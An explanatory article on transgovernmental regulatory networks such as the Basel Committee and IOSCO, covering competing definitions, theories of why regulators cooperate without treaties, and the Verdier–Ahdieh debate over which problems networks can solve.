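# Transgovernmental regulatory networks: how national regulators cooperate without treaties

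## What a transgovernmental regulatory network is

A transgovernmental regulatory network is a standing arrangement, not created by treaty, through which regulators from different countries deal with each other directly. Bank supervisors, securities commissions, competition authorities and environmental agencies belong to such networks. Their officials meet, share information, help with each other's investigations and draft common standards, and each regulator then acts under its own national law.

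The best-known case is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In 1988 the central bankers of the major financial powers used it to agree on a capital adequacy standard, a rule on how much of its own capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. In *The Real New World Order*, Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997) traces the committee to a simple agreement among central bank governors, who wrote its rules themselves and made decisions by consensus. No parliament ratified the 1988 standard. Each member applied it, through national law, to the banks it supervised.

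### The treaty route and the network route

Governments could have reached the same rule by treaty, but that would have taken more steps. Diplomats would have negotiated the text with advice from bank supervisors. In the traditional model described in Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004), each delegation speaks for its whole state with a single voice, that of the head of state or the foreign minister. If the finance ministry and the central bank disagree, they have to settle it at home beforehand. The governments then sign the treaty, but its terms usually bind a state only after ratification, and many constitutions require a parliamentary vote before a government may ratify. Once it has ratified, the state owes the other parties compliance under international law. If its statutes prevent it from complying, it must change them, and if it fails to do so it is in breach, whatever the domestic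 reason.

The supervisors in Basel skipped nearly all of this. The officials who wrote the standard came from the institutions that would apply it, and nobody signed on behalf of a state. The Basel Committee states in its current charter that it has no formal supranational authority, that its decisions "do not have legal force", and that it relies on its members' commitments. A country that ignores a Basel standard may annoy other members, but it does not break international law.

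Lawyers call the product soft law, meaning written standards or commitments that are not legally binding under international law. But once a national supervisor has written the capital standard into its own banking rules, a bank that falls short is breaking domestic law and faces penalties. In her 1997 essay, Slaughter calls this "the nationalization of international law", since the only binding rules are national ones. Although it was not binding internationally, the 1988 standard sharply affected the availability of credit in the world's most important economies, according to Slaughter (2003), in *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy*.

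Much of the cooperation between regulators is based on memoranda of understanding, which they prefer to treaties. In a memorandum, two or more agencies write down how they will cooperate, for example by answering each other's requests for documents, and they usually state that it is not binding. The agencies can promise only what they already have the power to do, so neither the cabinet nor the legislature has to negotiate or approve it. Some cooperation of this kind is based on a treaty, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, which sets out how two states' police and courts will help each other.

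Regulators outside banking have built networks too. Securities regulators have the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which emerged in 1984 and was incorporated by a private bill of the Quebec National Assembly, not by a treaty. Competition authorities, the agencies that police cartels and mergers, have the International Competition Network. Government bodies that test advanced AI systems have had the International Network of AI Safety Institutes since November 2024, though most of them have no power to regulate. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

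### Whose agenda: two definitions

Officials worked in these networks long before scholars had a term for them. Government networks for post and telecommunications began about a century before Slaughter's 2004 book. In 1972 the economist Francis Bator told a committee of the US Congress that separate departments routinely dealt with their counterparts abroad, through both informal and formal connections, and called this a central fact of foreign relations.

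The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, define transgovernmental relations as direct interactions among sub-units (departments or agencies) of different governments that are not controlled or closely guided by the policies of cabinets or chief executives. They distinguish these from transnational relations, in which at least one party is outside government, such as a multinational company, and from ordinary diplomacy, which includes summits where heads of state launch new initiatives.

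An agency meets their test if its political superiors do not steer it closely. This is a matter of degree, and the agency does not have to be defying them.

The concept then went out of fashion for more than a decade. Risse (2002), in *Transnational Actors and World Politics*, attributes this to the revival around 1980 of realism, which treats states as the main actors, and to a turn among its rivals towards cooperation between states. Regulators kept cooperating during those years, founding IOSCO and setting the Basel capital standard. Interest in the concept returned in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had cast doubt on state-centred theories, globalization was widely discussed, and cooperation among financial regulators had become hard to overlook.

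The revival produced a stricter definition from the same Thomas Risse, then publishing as Risse-Kappen. In *Bringing transnational relations back in*, Risse-Kappen (1995) counts regular dealings across borders as transnational if at least one party either stands outside the state or "does not operate on behalf of a national government". Officials are part of the state, so their dealings qualify only if at least one agency is pursuing its own agenda. Risse-Kappen thought that networks of officials frequently do this, sometimes even against the declared policy of their governments.

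The difference matters when, for example, two securities regulators exchange trading records in a fraud case their cabinets have never heard of. The cabinets generally approve of catching fraudsters and leave the details to the agencies. Keohane and Nye would count the exchange as transgovernmental because nobody at the top is guiding it closely. Risse-Kappen's test excludes it because both agencies are carrying out their governments' policy. Under that test, the exchange is excluded however often the agencies meet and however little the foreign ministry knows about it.

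Only cases in which an agency and its government want different things pass the stricter test. Keohane and Nye had already cited such cases from a 1969 United Nations study, which found "example after example" of ministers who used the governing body of their own specialized agency (the Food and Agriculture Organization for agriculture ministers, UNESCO for education ministers) to advocate policies that directly conflicted with their own government's policy towards the UN system as a whole.

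Which definition is better depends on what one wants to find out. The stricter one is necessary for studying whether officials have influence of their own in world politics, because cooperation that cabinets ordered is no evidence either way. But it is hard to apply, because an observer has to know what both the agency and the cabinet wanted, and neither tends to publish its disagreements with the other. The same committee might also meet the definition one year and not the next, after an election. A definition by form avoids these problems, because it requires only that an observer establish who the members are, that they deal with each other directly, and that no treaty created the arrangement. How independent the members are of their governments can then be investigated case by case.

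### The disaggregated state

Slaughter describes a disaggregated state, a collection of agencies, courts and legislatures that each have their own dealings abroad, alongside those of the foreign ministry. International lawyers and political scientists had long treated states as single actors with a single will. They knew this was a fiction, but it predicted events well enough. Slaughter proposes to look at international affairs the way people already look at domestic government. Americans, for example, can speak of "the government" and still tell the White House from Congress, the courts and the regulatory agencies.

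The book defines a network as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" across borders. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes judges who negotiate over a bankruptcy that spans two countries and legislators who coordinate their positions on the death penalty, as well as regulators, whose networks are the densest. It doesn't require autonomy, so an agency that faithfully carries out cabinet policy qualifies, as does one that defies it.

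Slaughter holds that the state remains the most important actor, although people often misread the idea of disaggregation as a prediction of the state's decline. The state's parts go on representing national interests, and it can still act as a unit when it needs to, most obviously in a decision to go to war. Disaggregation is a claim about the channels through which states deal with each other and doesn't settle who is in charge at home. The idea is also partly a vision, and Slaughter describes the book's chapter on a world order built from such networks as "equal parts fact and imagination". The factual half, which shows that officials of many kinds meet across borders, is much better supported.

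### What networks do, and where they sit

Slaughter classifies networks in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is by function. In an information network, members exchange knowledge and distil it into best practice. The International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and its Dutch equivalent founded, is an information network despite its name. It holds conferences where environmental regulators share their experience, offers technical assistance and posts training videos online.

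Members of an enforcement network go further and help each other apply national law in actual cases. The US Justice Department's antitrust division and the European Commission developed a practice called positive comity. Comity is the deference one state shows another's laws. Positive comity extends the reach of each side's laws without changing them, because each authority alerts the other to violations in the other's territory, on the understanding that the one with jurisdiction will act.

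Harmonization networks align national rules. The Basel capital standard did this, but it fits awkwardly with Slaughter's account, in which harmonization networks typically have a treaty or an executive agreement behind them, because the Basel supervisors had neither. The categories also overlap in practice, since regulators can hardly enforce or harmonize anything together without exchanging information. A network is best classified by its main activity at a given time. Harmonization draws most of the political criticism, from critics who say that technical talk hides choices with winners and losers.

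The other way to sort networks is by setting. Slaughter explains it most fully in the 2003 essay, focusing on who authorized the officials to meet. Some networks operate within an established international organization. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, spends much of its time convening national officials who work on the same problem, so that they can make recommendations or draft a model code. These groups are the least clear case, because the OECD itself is based on a treaty. They count as networks only in the sense that no treaty created those particular groups.

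Other networks form under an executive agreement, a deal between heads of government that, unlike a treaty, does not go to the legislature for approval. In 1995 the US president and the president of the European Commission adopted the New Transatlantic Agenda, and meetings between lower-level officials on both sides multiplied. Slaughter acknowledges that many of these contacts were emerging anyway and that the agreement encouraged them. This category is therefore hard to separate cleanly from the remaining one.

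The remaining category is the spontaneous network, which regulators set up on their own initiative without an overarching formal agreement. The Basel Committee is the leading example. Slaughter also includes the many memoranda between pairs of agencies, which have no committee and often no name. Spontaneous networks attract the most suspicion because nobody outside the agencies approved them in advance.

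A network's place in one classification doesn't determine its place in the other. The fact that a network only exchanges information doesn't show who authorized it, and a spontaneous network may do any of the three jobs.

### What a network is not

The body most similar to a transgovernmental regulatory network is the treaty organization, such as the International Monetary Fund. Its members are states, a treaty establishes it, and it has legal personality, meaning that it can hold rights and duties in its own name. Regulators' networks in the strict sense have none of these features. According to *International organizations*, by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF, the Basel Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. Its members are institutions, so a country may send both its central bank and its bank supervisor. A network can acquire an office and a staff and remain a network, although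 scholars in the 1990s often added that such bodies had no headquarters or stationery.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007) points out in *Varieties of Cooperation* that networks are common in some policy areas, while treaty organizations still dominate in others.

Informal summits are harder to distinguish from networks, because the G7 and the G20 also have no founding treaty and their commitments are not legally binding either. The difference is the rank of the participants. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, reserve the word network for officials of line departments, the ministries and agencies responsible for a specific subject such as health or transport. They class bodies that meet at the level of ministers, ambassadors or above as informal intergovernmental organizations. Leaders can strike political bargains and commit their countries to them. Officials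 in a network can settle technical matters and carry out what the leaders agreed, though Manulak and Snidal admit that technical and political matters overlap.

Slaughter draws no such line and counts the G7 and the G20 as government networks. The disagreement matters for interpreting counts of these bodies. Manulak and Snidal report that the number of informal intergovernmental organizations has grown from 27 to over 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has grown from 320 to 340. Those are counts of high-level bodies, so they do not show how many regulators' networks exist or whether that number has grown.

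Everyone in a transgovernmental regulatory network works for a government, which can in principle call them to account or replace them. This distinguishes the networks from private standard-setters, which can look very similar from outside. The International Accounting Standards Board, for example, has no more legal authority than the Basel Committee, and many governments require companies to follow its rules, but its members hold no public office. The same is true of some members of the "global policy networks" of officials, companies and campaign groups that the United Nations promoted around 2000. Slaughter objects that in those networks it is never clear who is exercising power on behalf of whom.

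Finally, regulatory networks differ from epistemic communities. The political scientist Peter Haas popularized that term in 1992 for networks of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The economists who advise on bank capital form one, and many Basel supervisors surely belong to it. People belong to an epistemic community because of their expertise, but to a regulators' network because of the office they hold. A bank supervisor who retires to become a professor stays in the epistemic community but leaves the regulators' network when a successor takes over.

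## Why regulators form networks: the competing explanations

Bank supervisors set up their standing committee in 1974. Insurance supervisors, whose industry also crosses borders, did not form a network until 1994, and competition authorities did not form one until 2001. A good explanation of networks should account for such differences in timing, who joins, and whose rules become the common standard.

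The literature offers four competing explanations. The functional explanation is that networks form because markets have outgrown national regulators. The agency-interest explanation is that officials form networks to benefit their own agencies. The domestic-pressure explanation is that regulators cooperate abroad to escape political pressure at home. The power explanation is that the states with the largest markets decide which networks matter and what they do.

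### Function: markets that outgrow their regulators

Before the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995, no regulator knew how dangerous its trading position was. Simmons (2001) explains in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that the information was scattered between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulatory agencies signed agreements to share information about the positions of firms that traded through those exchanges and clearing houses.

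According to the functional explanation, regulators form networks as a normal response to cross-border trade. A regulator whose powers stop at the border cannot see everything it needs to, and only a foreign regulator can supply the missing records or act against an offender abroad. Treaties are too slow for this, because a product may change before parliaments ratify the text that covers it, and revising the text means starting again. Regulators who deal directly with each other can agree on a rule sooner and amend it when it stops working.

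One explanation is that networks let governments act faster than treaties do. Slaughter is its best-known proponent. *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2000), a summary of a talk by Slaughter, uses the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 as its example. The chairman of the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary contacted their counterparts abroad to coordinate a cut in interest rates, without going through the State Department. A treaty would have taken too long to help. *Assessing Theories of Global Governance* (Bradford, 2003) adds that networks let governments respond to a common problem without ceding sovereignty to an international organization.

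In a 2002 study of networks in securities, competition and environmental regulation, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala attributed their growth to economic interdependence, new technology and the expansion of domestic regulation. This expansion matters because a securities commission needs a foreign counterpart to cooperate with, and for much of the twentieth century many countries had no securities commission.

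Raustiala mainly argued that networks would supplement and strengthen the treaty system, not replace it as some enthusiasts expected. Officials find a treaty easier to negotiate when they have worked together for years and their national rules have grown more alike. Where politics rules out a treaty, a network can do some of what the treaty would have done. Networks also train and equip weaker agencies, which makes states better able to comply with the treaties they sign. Slaughter (2004), in *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks*, adopts the point that converging national laws can open the way to formal agreements, and expects networks to operate alongside traditional international organizations.

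Competition policy is a hard test of this complementarity thesis. The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) dropped the subject from their negotiations in 2004, and the International Competition Network has carried on without a worldwide treaty. It has filled a gap, as Raustiala said networks could. But a government that never wanted a treaty can cite the network as proof that the world doesn't need one. Until a treaty appears, an observer cannot easily tell whether the network is helping to prepare for one or delaying it.

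The functional explanation has more trouble with the contrast between finance and trade. Trade has the WTO, with binding rules and a procedure for settling disputes. If governments build institutions to reduce uncertainty and transaction costs, Simmons asks, why did they not build an equally strong one for the huge and volatile flows of international finance? The functional reply, which Simmons largely accepts, is that financial products change too fast for detailed treaties.

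Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, gives a historical explanation. The planners of the postwar economic order created treaty organizations for currencies and planned one for trade. They saw no need for one to regulate private international finance because they expected governments to restrict capital movements tightly. When the fixed exchange rate system collapsed in the 1970s, regulators suddenly faced cross-border problems. They had no authority to conclude binding agreements, so they built informal networks. Later regulators kept these networks and revised them in small steps, even after major crises. If this is right, the survival of networks in finance is poor evidence that they work better than a treaty would.

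The functional explanation would be in doubt if two markets were equally international and equally technical but only one had an active network. Verdier describes a case close to this, in which detailed Basel rules on bank capital coexisted for years with negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. The functional explanation could account for the difference if a failing bank endangers other banks more than a failing insurer endangers other insurers. But researchers would have to measure that danger independently, because if they inferred the need for a network from its existence, the explanation would fit every case.

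### Agency interest: what officials get out of it

A shared problem gives governments a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why their agencies do so directly. According to the agency-interest explanation, agencies cooperate because a network gives them things they lack at home. They get information, such as the foreign bank records they need to prove a fraud case. They gain standing when an agency head can tell the legislature that a draft rule follows the international standard, an argument that rival departments cannot match. A network can also give an agency some freedom from its own government, since ministers find it awkward to reopen a text that experts from a dozen countries have already settled.

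Keohane and Nye identified two conditions that favour such relations: extensive personal contact among officials of different countries, and conflicts of interest between departments of the same government. The two conditions may work in sequence. Officials meet repeatedly, perhaps at first because their governments sent them to the same conference, and discover that they agree with their foreign counterparts more than with other departments at home. An environment ministry that keeps losing to the industry ministry in cabinet may then ally with environment ministries elsewhere and bring a common position home. International organizations help by bringing potential allies together and influencing how everyone defines the issue.

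Cabinets could stop this if they noticed it, but Bradford points out that heads of government can monitor relatively independent agencies only imperfectly, because the agencies have the expertise and control the information. The same motive may explain why the arrangements stay informal, since a network lets regulators cooperate without international oversight. In Verdier's account, regulators value some cooperation but also want to keep their extensive powers at home, so they resist both binding rules and such oversight.

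If this explanation is right, agencies with more freedom should be the keenest members. *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation* (Bach and Newman, 2014), a statistical study of securities and insurance regulation, found that jurisdictions were much more likely to join the relevant network if their regulators were independent or if the regulated industry made up a large share of their economy.

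The result for independence fits the explanation, though other interpretations are possible. Independent agencies may want to join more than others, or they may want it equally but have no minister who can stop them. Governments that create independent regulators may also be the ones that favour international cooperation. The result for industry size suggests other explanations, because a large industry creates both a greater need for supervision and more political pressure on the supervisor.

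Some networks seem to serve the leaders whom, on this explanation, officials are trying to escape. The Asian crisis supports the functional explanation but fits this one poorly, because the Carnegie Endowment's summary describes President Clinton as confronting the crisis through the existing networks of US agencies. In 2009, the G20 leaders themselves established the Financial Stability Board, a network that coordinates the work of other financial networks. Manulak and Snidal generalize from such links, treating leaders' informal bodies and officials' networks as parts of one system.

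The autonomy explanation would be most damaged if agencies under tight ministerial control formed networks as readily as independent ones. *Relational dynamics under close supervision* examines the bodies that oversee the quality of regulation, a suitable group because they have little autonomy from central government. These bodies have multiplied around the world without creating many formal channels for cooperation across borders, roughly as the explanation predicts. But they still cooperate to some extent, so autonomy can hardly be a requirement.

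### Domestic pressure: the regulator's dilemma

Regulators often disagree about whether to have a common rule at all. In 1992, talks in IOSCO on a capital standard for securities firms broke down after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) turned against it. Four years earlier, US bank regulators, who also dealt with an international industry, had helped to create the Basel standard.

In *Capital Rules*, David Singer (2004) set out to explain why some regulators campaign for harmonization while others resist it. He treats the regulator as an agent acting on behalf of the legislature, the principal, which can overrule or punish it. Legislators want a financial regulator to keep the financial system stable, because voters blame them for crises, and to keep national firms competitive with foreign ones, because those firms complain loudly when they cannot compete.

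The two demands conflict over bank capital. A higher capital requirement makes a bank safer but raises its costs, so competitors from countries with lower requirements can undercut it. Suppose that legislators will tolerate no requirement below 5%, because anything lower looks reckless. Foreign banks face a requirement of 4%, and domestic banks will persuade legislators to intervene if their own requirement is more than two percentage points higher. The regulator can therefore choose any requirement from 5% to 6%, and has no particular reason to consult anyone abroad.

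Then a large bank fails, and legislators insist on at least 8%. The ceiling is still 6% because foreign banks are at 4%, so no national rule can satisfy both limits. If the regulator tightens to 8%, domestic banks lose business and lobby the legislature, and if it stays at 6%, it takes the blame for the next failure. But the ceiling depends on what foreign regulators do. If the regulator can persuade them to move to 8% as well, the ceiling rises to 10% and it can safely adopt the 8% rule.

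Foreign competition can create the same problem. If foreign regulators cut their requirement from 4% to 2%, the ceiling at home drops to 4%, below the original floor of 5%, even though no bank has failed. The regulator should therefore seek an international rule when confidence in the stability of its firms falls or when competition from loosely regulated foreign firms grows. At other times it has little to gain from such a rule and may resist being constrained by one.

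The argument explains why a regulator wants harmonization better than it explains why the others agree, since regulators whose banks profit from the lower requirement have strong reason to refuse. It fits US motives well in the run-up to the 1988 capital accord, which began with a bargain between the United States and Britain. By Simmons's account, US regulators worried about declining capital and feared that stricter rules at home would handicap their banks. Those concerns don't explain why Japan, Germany and France then went along.

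Later research supports the idea that firms' interests influence international negotiations, but it suggests a different route. According to *The political economy of financial regulation*, the probability that a regulator opposes an international initiative rises by 30% if its national champion, the country's leading bank, opposes it. Regulators who had worked in large banks drove the effect, and smaller banks had no influence even where their combined market share was larger. In Singer's account, firms work through legislators who threaten the regulator, whereas these regulators may have sided with the leading bank without being threatened.

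A regulator that tightened its rules alone after a crisis, despite lax foreign competitors, would be evidence against Singer's explanation. The United States after 2008 is a partial example. Kessels argues that it moved first in re-regulating finance and used its market power to set the G20's reform agenda, to keep business from moving to laxer jurisdictions. Singer would expect that aim, but a regulator facing Singer's dilemma would have been more hesitant to go first. The dilemma also concerns rules that cost firms money, so it explains much less about networks whose members only exchange information.

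### Power: large markets and their followers

Proponents of the power explanation argue that the United States could move first because so many foreign firms need access to its market. In their account, a government with a large market sets a rule for its own domestic reasons. Foreign firms must comply to do business there, and their regulators often find it simplest to adopt a similar rule. If those regulators refuse and this causes harm, the large-market government looks for a way to change their position. It may use a network, a treaty organization or a series of bilateral deals, whichever suits it best.

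In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued more generally that the governments of the largest markets choose the forum and get other governments to follow. They might choose networks, according to Verdier, because great powers can wield influence more easily in fragmented, informal settings than in strong collective institutions.

Simmons worked out a detailed version for finance, where the United States and Britain had exceptional weight. US shares made up nearly half the value of the world's stock markets at the time, and an American or a Briton had chaired the Basel Committee for 19 of its first 27 or so years. Simmons assumes that the dominant financial centre changes its own rules first and will not reverse them even if others object. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the new rules and whether the dominant centre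 suffers if they don't.

Regulators have a strong incentive to copy other countries' bank capital rules, because a bank from a country without recognized rules looks risky to its trading partners. Countries that don't adopt such rules can also cause serious harm abroad, since a weak foreign bank can spread losses to American ones. Simmons expects market pressure to be the main reason regulators adopt the rules, with an international body supplying information and technical help. In a 1994 survey of 129 countries, all had some capital requirement and 92% reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's, although only a few had helped write the standard.

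Rules against money laundering are just as important to the United States, but other countries gain little by copying them, because strict reporting in New York makes secrecy in Liechtenstein more valuable. Congress first acted alone by threatening to shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the US clearing system, but this achieved very little. The Financial Action Task Force, which governments founded in 1989, then applied pressure collectively. Its members review each other's laws, and it publicly lists countries that it considers uncooperative. Turkey, for several years the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, changed its laws significantly after the Task Force sanctioned it.

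The incentives were reversed for accounting standards. Foreign companies had strong reasons to adopt US standards, since the SEC required them for a listing on a US exchange, but the United States lost little if they didn't. For 1993, Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of 1.8 billion marks under American ones. Companies adjusted one by one, without much political pressure, and US regulators gave the international accounting body little support.

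In this explanation, unlike the functional one, a regulator that copies the dominant centre's rule may be better off than if it refused, but worse off than if nobody had introduced the rule. Simmons concludes that most of the financial harmonization of the 1980s and 1990s was imposed in this sense, rather than being cooperation for mutual gain. The networks it produced could still look consensual, because members signed voluntarily once the alternatives had become worse.

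The model's weakest assumption is that the dominant centre can largely ignore foreign competition. Singer's dilemma exists only because a regulator cannot ignore it, and in Simmons's own account of bank capital, US regulators worried about foreign competition. Perhaps the size of the US market weakened this constraint without removing it. In that case the two explanations are compatible, because domestic pressure gives a powerful regulator a motive to seek a common rule and the size of its market lets it obtain one.

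Bach and Newman (2007) argue that market size does not adequately explain Europe's growing influence on global rules, because Europe had to build agencies able to write and enforce rules before it could make full use of its market. Power theorists can accept that amendment. They would have more difficulty explaining a network that repeatedly led large-market governments to adopt rules they had opposed, or that spread a small country's rule over those governments' objections.

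### When governments choose a network over a treaty

Large states use treaties too, so power alone does not determine which form cooperation takes. Rational design, a research programme in political science, treats the form of an institution as a deliberate response to the problem its members face. Researchers look at features of the problem such as how many parties there are, whether they disagree over the terms, how tempted they are to cheat and how uncertain they are about the future. They then ask what membership, powers and flexibility an institution would need to handle it. Whytock (2005), in *A Rational Design Theory of Transgovernmentalism*, applied this approach to cooperation between the European Union and the United States on merger review.

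The US and the EU may each review a merger between two multinational companies under their own competition law, and they can reach opposite results. In 2001 the US authorities cleared General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, subject to conditions, but the European Commission blocked it. Damro and Guay, in *Transatlantic Merger Relations*, argue that conflicting decisions like these create uncertainty in the market and can damage respect for regulators.

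On rational-design reasoning, several features of the case favour a network. Only two parties are involved, and they deal with each other constantly. Every merger is different, so detailed rules written in advance would often fit poorly. Each side can block a deal under its own law, so neither has to rely on the other's promises to protect its own consumers. When the companies allow the case teams to share confidential documents, regular calls between the teams remove many of the disagreements that come from looking at different evidence. A treaty would add the most if each government were strongly tempted to protect its own companies and could hide doing so, because both would then want monitoring and penalties.

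Merger review mixes formal and informal cooperation, however. Damro and Guay describe a series of formal agreements between the two governments as well as working groups. A single case that fits a theory also doesn't show how often the theory is right. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, objects that rational-design arguments still rest on plausible case studies without rigorous testing across many cases. Roger also thinks these arguments neglect domestic politics and power. A government may choose an informal arrangement because its legislature would reject a treaty, even if a treaty would solve the problem better.

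### Telling the explanations apart

Famous cases are often the least helpful for choosing between explanations, because they had many possible causes at once. The 1988 Basel Accord followed banking trouble, foreign competition and pressure from the two dominant financial centres, and the officials who negotiated it also stood to gain. The lesser-known memoranda of understanding between securities regulators are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

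Simmons reports that by the end of 1997, US regulators had registered more than 90 information-sharing arrangements with IOSCO, British regulators 45, French regulators 28 and Japanese regulators only 4. The power model had predicted little harmonization in this area, because other countries had no market incentive to cooperate and cross-border fraud did the United States only limited harm. Simmons calls this the model's most uncomfortable fit and admits to probably underestimating the harm. The functional explanation fits better, because investigators needed foreign records and a memorandum was an easy way to obtain them.

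Power still influenced which countries made such arrangements with each other. Of the 49 countries whose regulators had made them, 21 had made their first with the United States. Domestic institutions also mattered, as in Germany, where regulators signed none before 1995. Until then, the federal states had supervised the country's exchanges, so a wish to cooperate would have made little difference without a national agency able to sign.

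All four explanations usually take the participants' preferences as given, but networks may change those preferences. Before the 2008 crisis, the United States and the European Union wanted broadly similar financial rules. Newman and Posner trace that agreement partly to earlier international soft law, which had influenced domestic political contests (*Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation*). An analyst who compares only the rules and preferences of a mature network could therefore mistake the network's effects for its causes. The predictions below are easiest to test on a network's early years.

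| Explanation | Timing | Membership | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Soon after markets or technology outgrow national rules | Regulators whose information or help the others need | Technical rules and procedures that members revise often |
| Agency interest | Once officials meet regularly and have conflicts with other departments at home | Independent agencies sooner than closely supervised ones | Information exchange and soft law that leave each agency's powers intact |
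| Domestic pressure | After a financial crisis, or as laxly regulated foreign firms gain ground | Regulators caught in the dilemma and those who supervise their firms' main competitors | Common minimum standards that spare national firms a disadvantage |
| Power | After a large-market state changes its own rules and others' responses harm it | States that the large-market governments need to persuade or pressure | Rules close to those of the largest markets |

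## Which problems a network can solve: the argument between Verdier and Zaring

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier (2009) argued that networks can solve fairly simple problems, where states' interests converge, but are likely to fail where states disagree about which rule to adopt or where a state can gain by breaking the rule. He was answering Slaughter, who imagined a world order resting on an "increasingly dense lattice" of government networks. David Zaring, a legal scholar who had written about financial networks since the 1990s, defended networks against Verdier's criticism.

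### Verdier's premises

Verdier's argument starts from the legal and political checks that tie national regulators to domestic constituencies. In his summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, he said these checks keep regulators from pursuing the best policy for the world for its own sake. Much of the pressure comes through the legislature, as in Singer's account.

Some constituencies have much more contact with regulators than others. In the 2013 article, Verdier cites Kimberly Krawiec's analysis of US regulators' informal meetings on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. Financial institutions, industry groups and law firms accounted for 93.1% of the meetings, and public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups for 6.9%. These figures don't show that regulators made concessions, but regulators with so much industry contact will know exactly what a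 foreign standard would cost their banks.

This premise seems to contradict the agency-interest explanation, in which officials use networks to gain some freedom from their governments. Both can be true if legislators ignore most technical matters but step in when an important industry complains.

Verdier also argues that regulators have little to bargain with. A securities commission that wants a foreign counterpart to adopt its disclosure rules cannot offer lower tariffs in return, because it has no authority over tariffs. A government negotiating as a whole can make that kind of swap, which political scientists call issue linkage. Without it, Verdier expects regulators to settle their disagreements by weakening the standard until nobody objects, or by giving in to the most powerful states.

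Verdier also assumes that a network cannot monitor or punish its members. A regulator may accept a strict standard in good faith and later come under pressure at home to relax it. The other members may not find out, and if they do, the network has no penalty to impose. He therefore expects burdensome standards to break down over time.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the problem. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from acting alike and no one gains by deviating. Competition authorities pursuing a cartel that is illegal in all their countries face this kind of problem, and they mostly need to know whom to contact. Slaughter quotes Joel Klein, a former head of US antitrust enforcement, praising programmes where "frontline enforcers can meet one another and try to solve common practical problems."

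In a distributive problem, all parties would rather agree than not, but they disagree over which standard to adopt because each standard favours someone. Verdier's example is a common rule on resale price agreements, in which a manufacturer dictates what shops may charge. In an enforcement problem, each party can gain by breaking the agreement, even though all are better off if everyone keeps it. For example, a regulator might obtain records from a foreign regulator under a memorandum of understanding and then ignore that regulator's request for records in return.

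Verdier concludes that networks can handle coordination problems but struggle with the other two kinds. He looked for this pattern in the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the International Competition Network. Regulators in developed capital markets had cooperated well against securities fraud, and competition authorities had reduced delays and procedural conflicts in merger review. But banks gradually obtained looser application of the Basel capital standard. Offshore financial centres, many of which attract customers with lax and secretive rules, cooperated on securities enforcement only amid tension and pressure from powerful countries.

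### Disagreeing about the standard

A numerical example illustrates how a distributive problem differs from an enforcement problem. The payoffs in this example and the next are invented, not estimated.

Suppose two securities regulators have to choose between disclosure forms A and B. Companies benefit if they can use one form in both countries. If both regulators choose A, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 2, because A is the first regulator's existing form and the second has to retrain its staff. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose different forms, each gets 0.

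Each regulator prefers its own form, but neither would abandon a common form once the other was using it, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. If both use A, for example, switching to B would reduce the second regulator's payoff from 2 to 0.

Regulators can still do badly while trying to agree on a common form. Suppose that each holds out for its own form 60% of the time and gives way 40% of the time. At those rates, neither can do better by changing how often it holds out. Yet they match only 48% of the time, and each averages 1.2 points, well below the 2 it would have had by conceding. Issue linkage would help. If the regulators could settle a second, similar dispute at the same time, each could win one and lose one, for a total of 5 points each.

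Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, bases his defence of networks on games of this kind. He objects that Verdier separates distributive problems from coordination problems, because he sees a distributive problem as a coordination problem in which the regulators prefer different solutions. The obstacle, in his view, is that neither regulator knows what the other will do, so anything that makes their expectations converge will solve the problem, even if one of them dislikes the solution.

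Networks can influence expectations in several ways. Members who meet for years learn which of their counterparts are bluffing. When other members adopt form A, a holdout can see which form is likely to prevail. A published model form may become what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. In Schelling's standard example, two friends who have to meet in New York without having arranged a place might both think of Grand Central Station. Ahdieh also borrows a point from the legal scholar Amir Licht, who thought a small country's regulator might find it more respectable to yield to IOSCO than to the SEC.

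The record in finance supports Ahdieh on this point, and some of the best evidence comes from Verdier. In the 2013 article, Verdier counts removing duplicate requirements for cross-border business as an area of relative success. In 1998, for example, IOSCO adopted a standard form for the non-financial information that companies disclose when they sell securities abroad. The form closely followed the American one. So the regulators did solve a distributive problem through a network, and did so on the strongest member's terms, as Verdier had said they often would.

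As Ahdieh himself states, his argument holds only if each regulator prefers a common standard to keeping its own. If each regulator in the example instead got 2.2 points when both kept their own forms, a common form would still be better overall, yielding 5 points in total rather than 4.4. But the second regulator would drop from 2.2 to 2 by accepting form A, so it would refuse unless someone compensated it. The first regulator would gain 0.8, so it could compensate the second and still be better off, but it has nothing to offer.

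The lack of issue linkage does the most harm in this case. Strictly speaking, the changed example is no longer a distributive problem, since one side now prefers no agreement. Many offshore centres are probably in that position. Ahdieh replies that even these centres want to belong to the world's financial markets. That is surely right, but a centre can want access to those markets without wanting their strict rules.

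### Keeping to the standard

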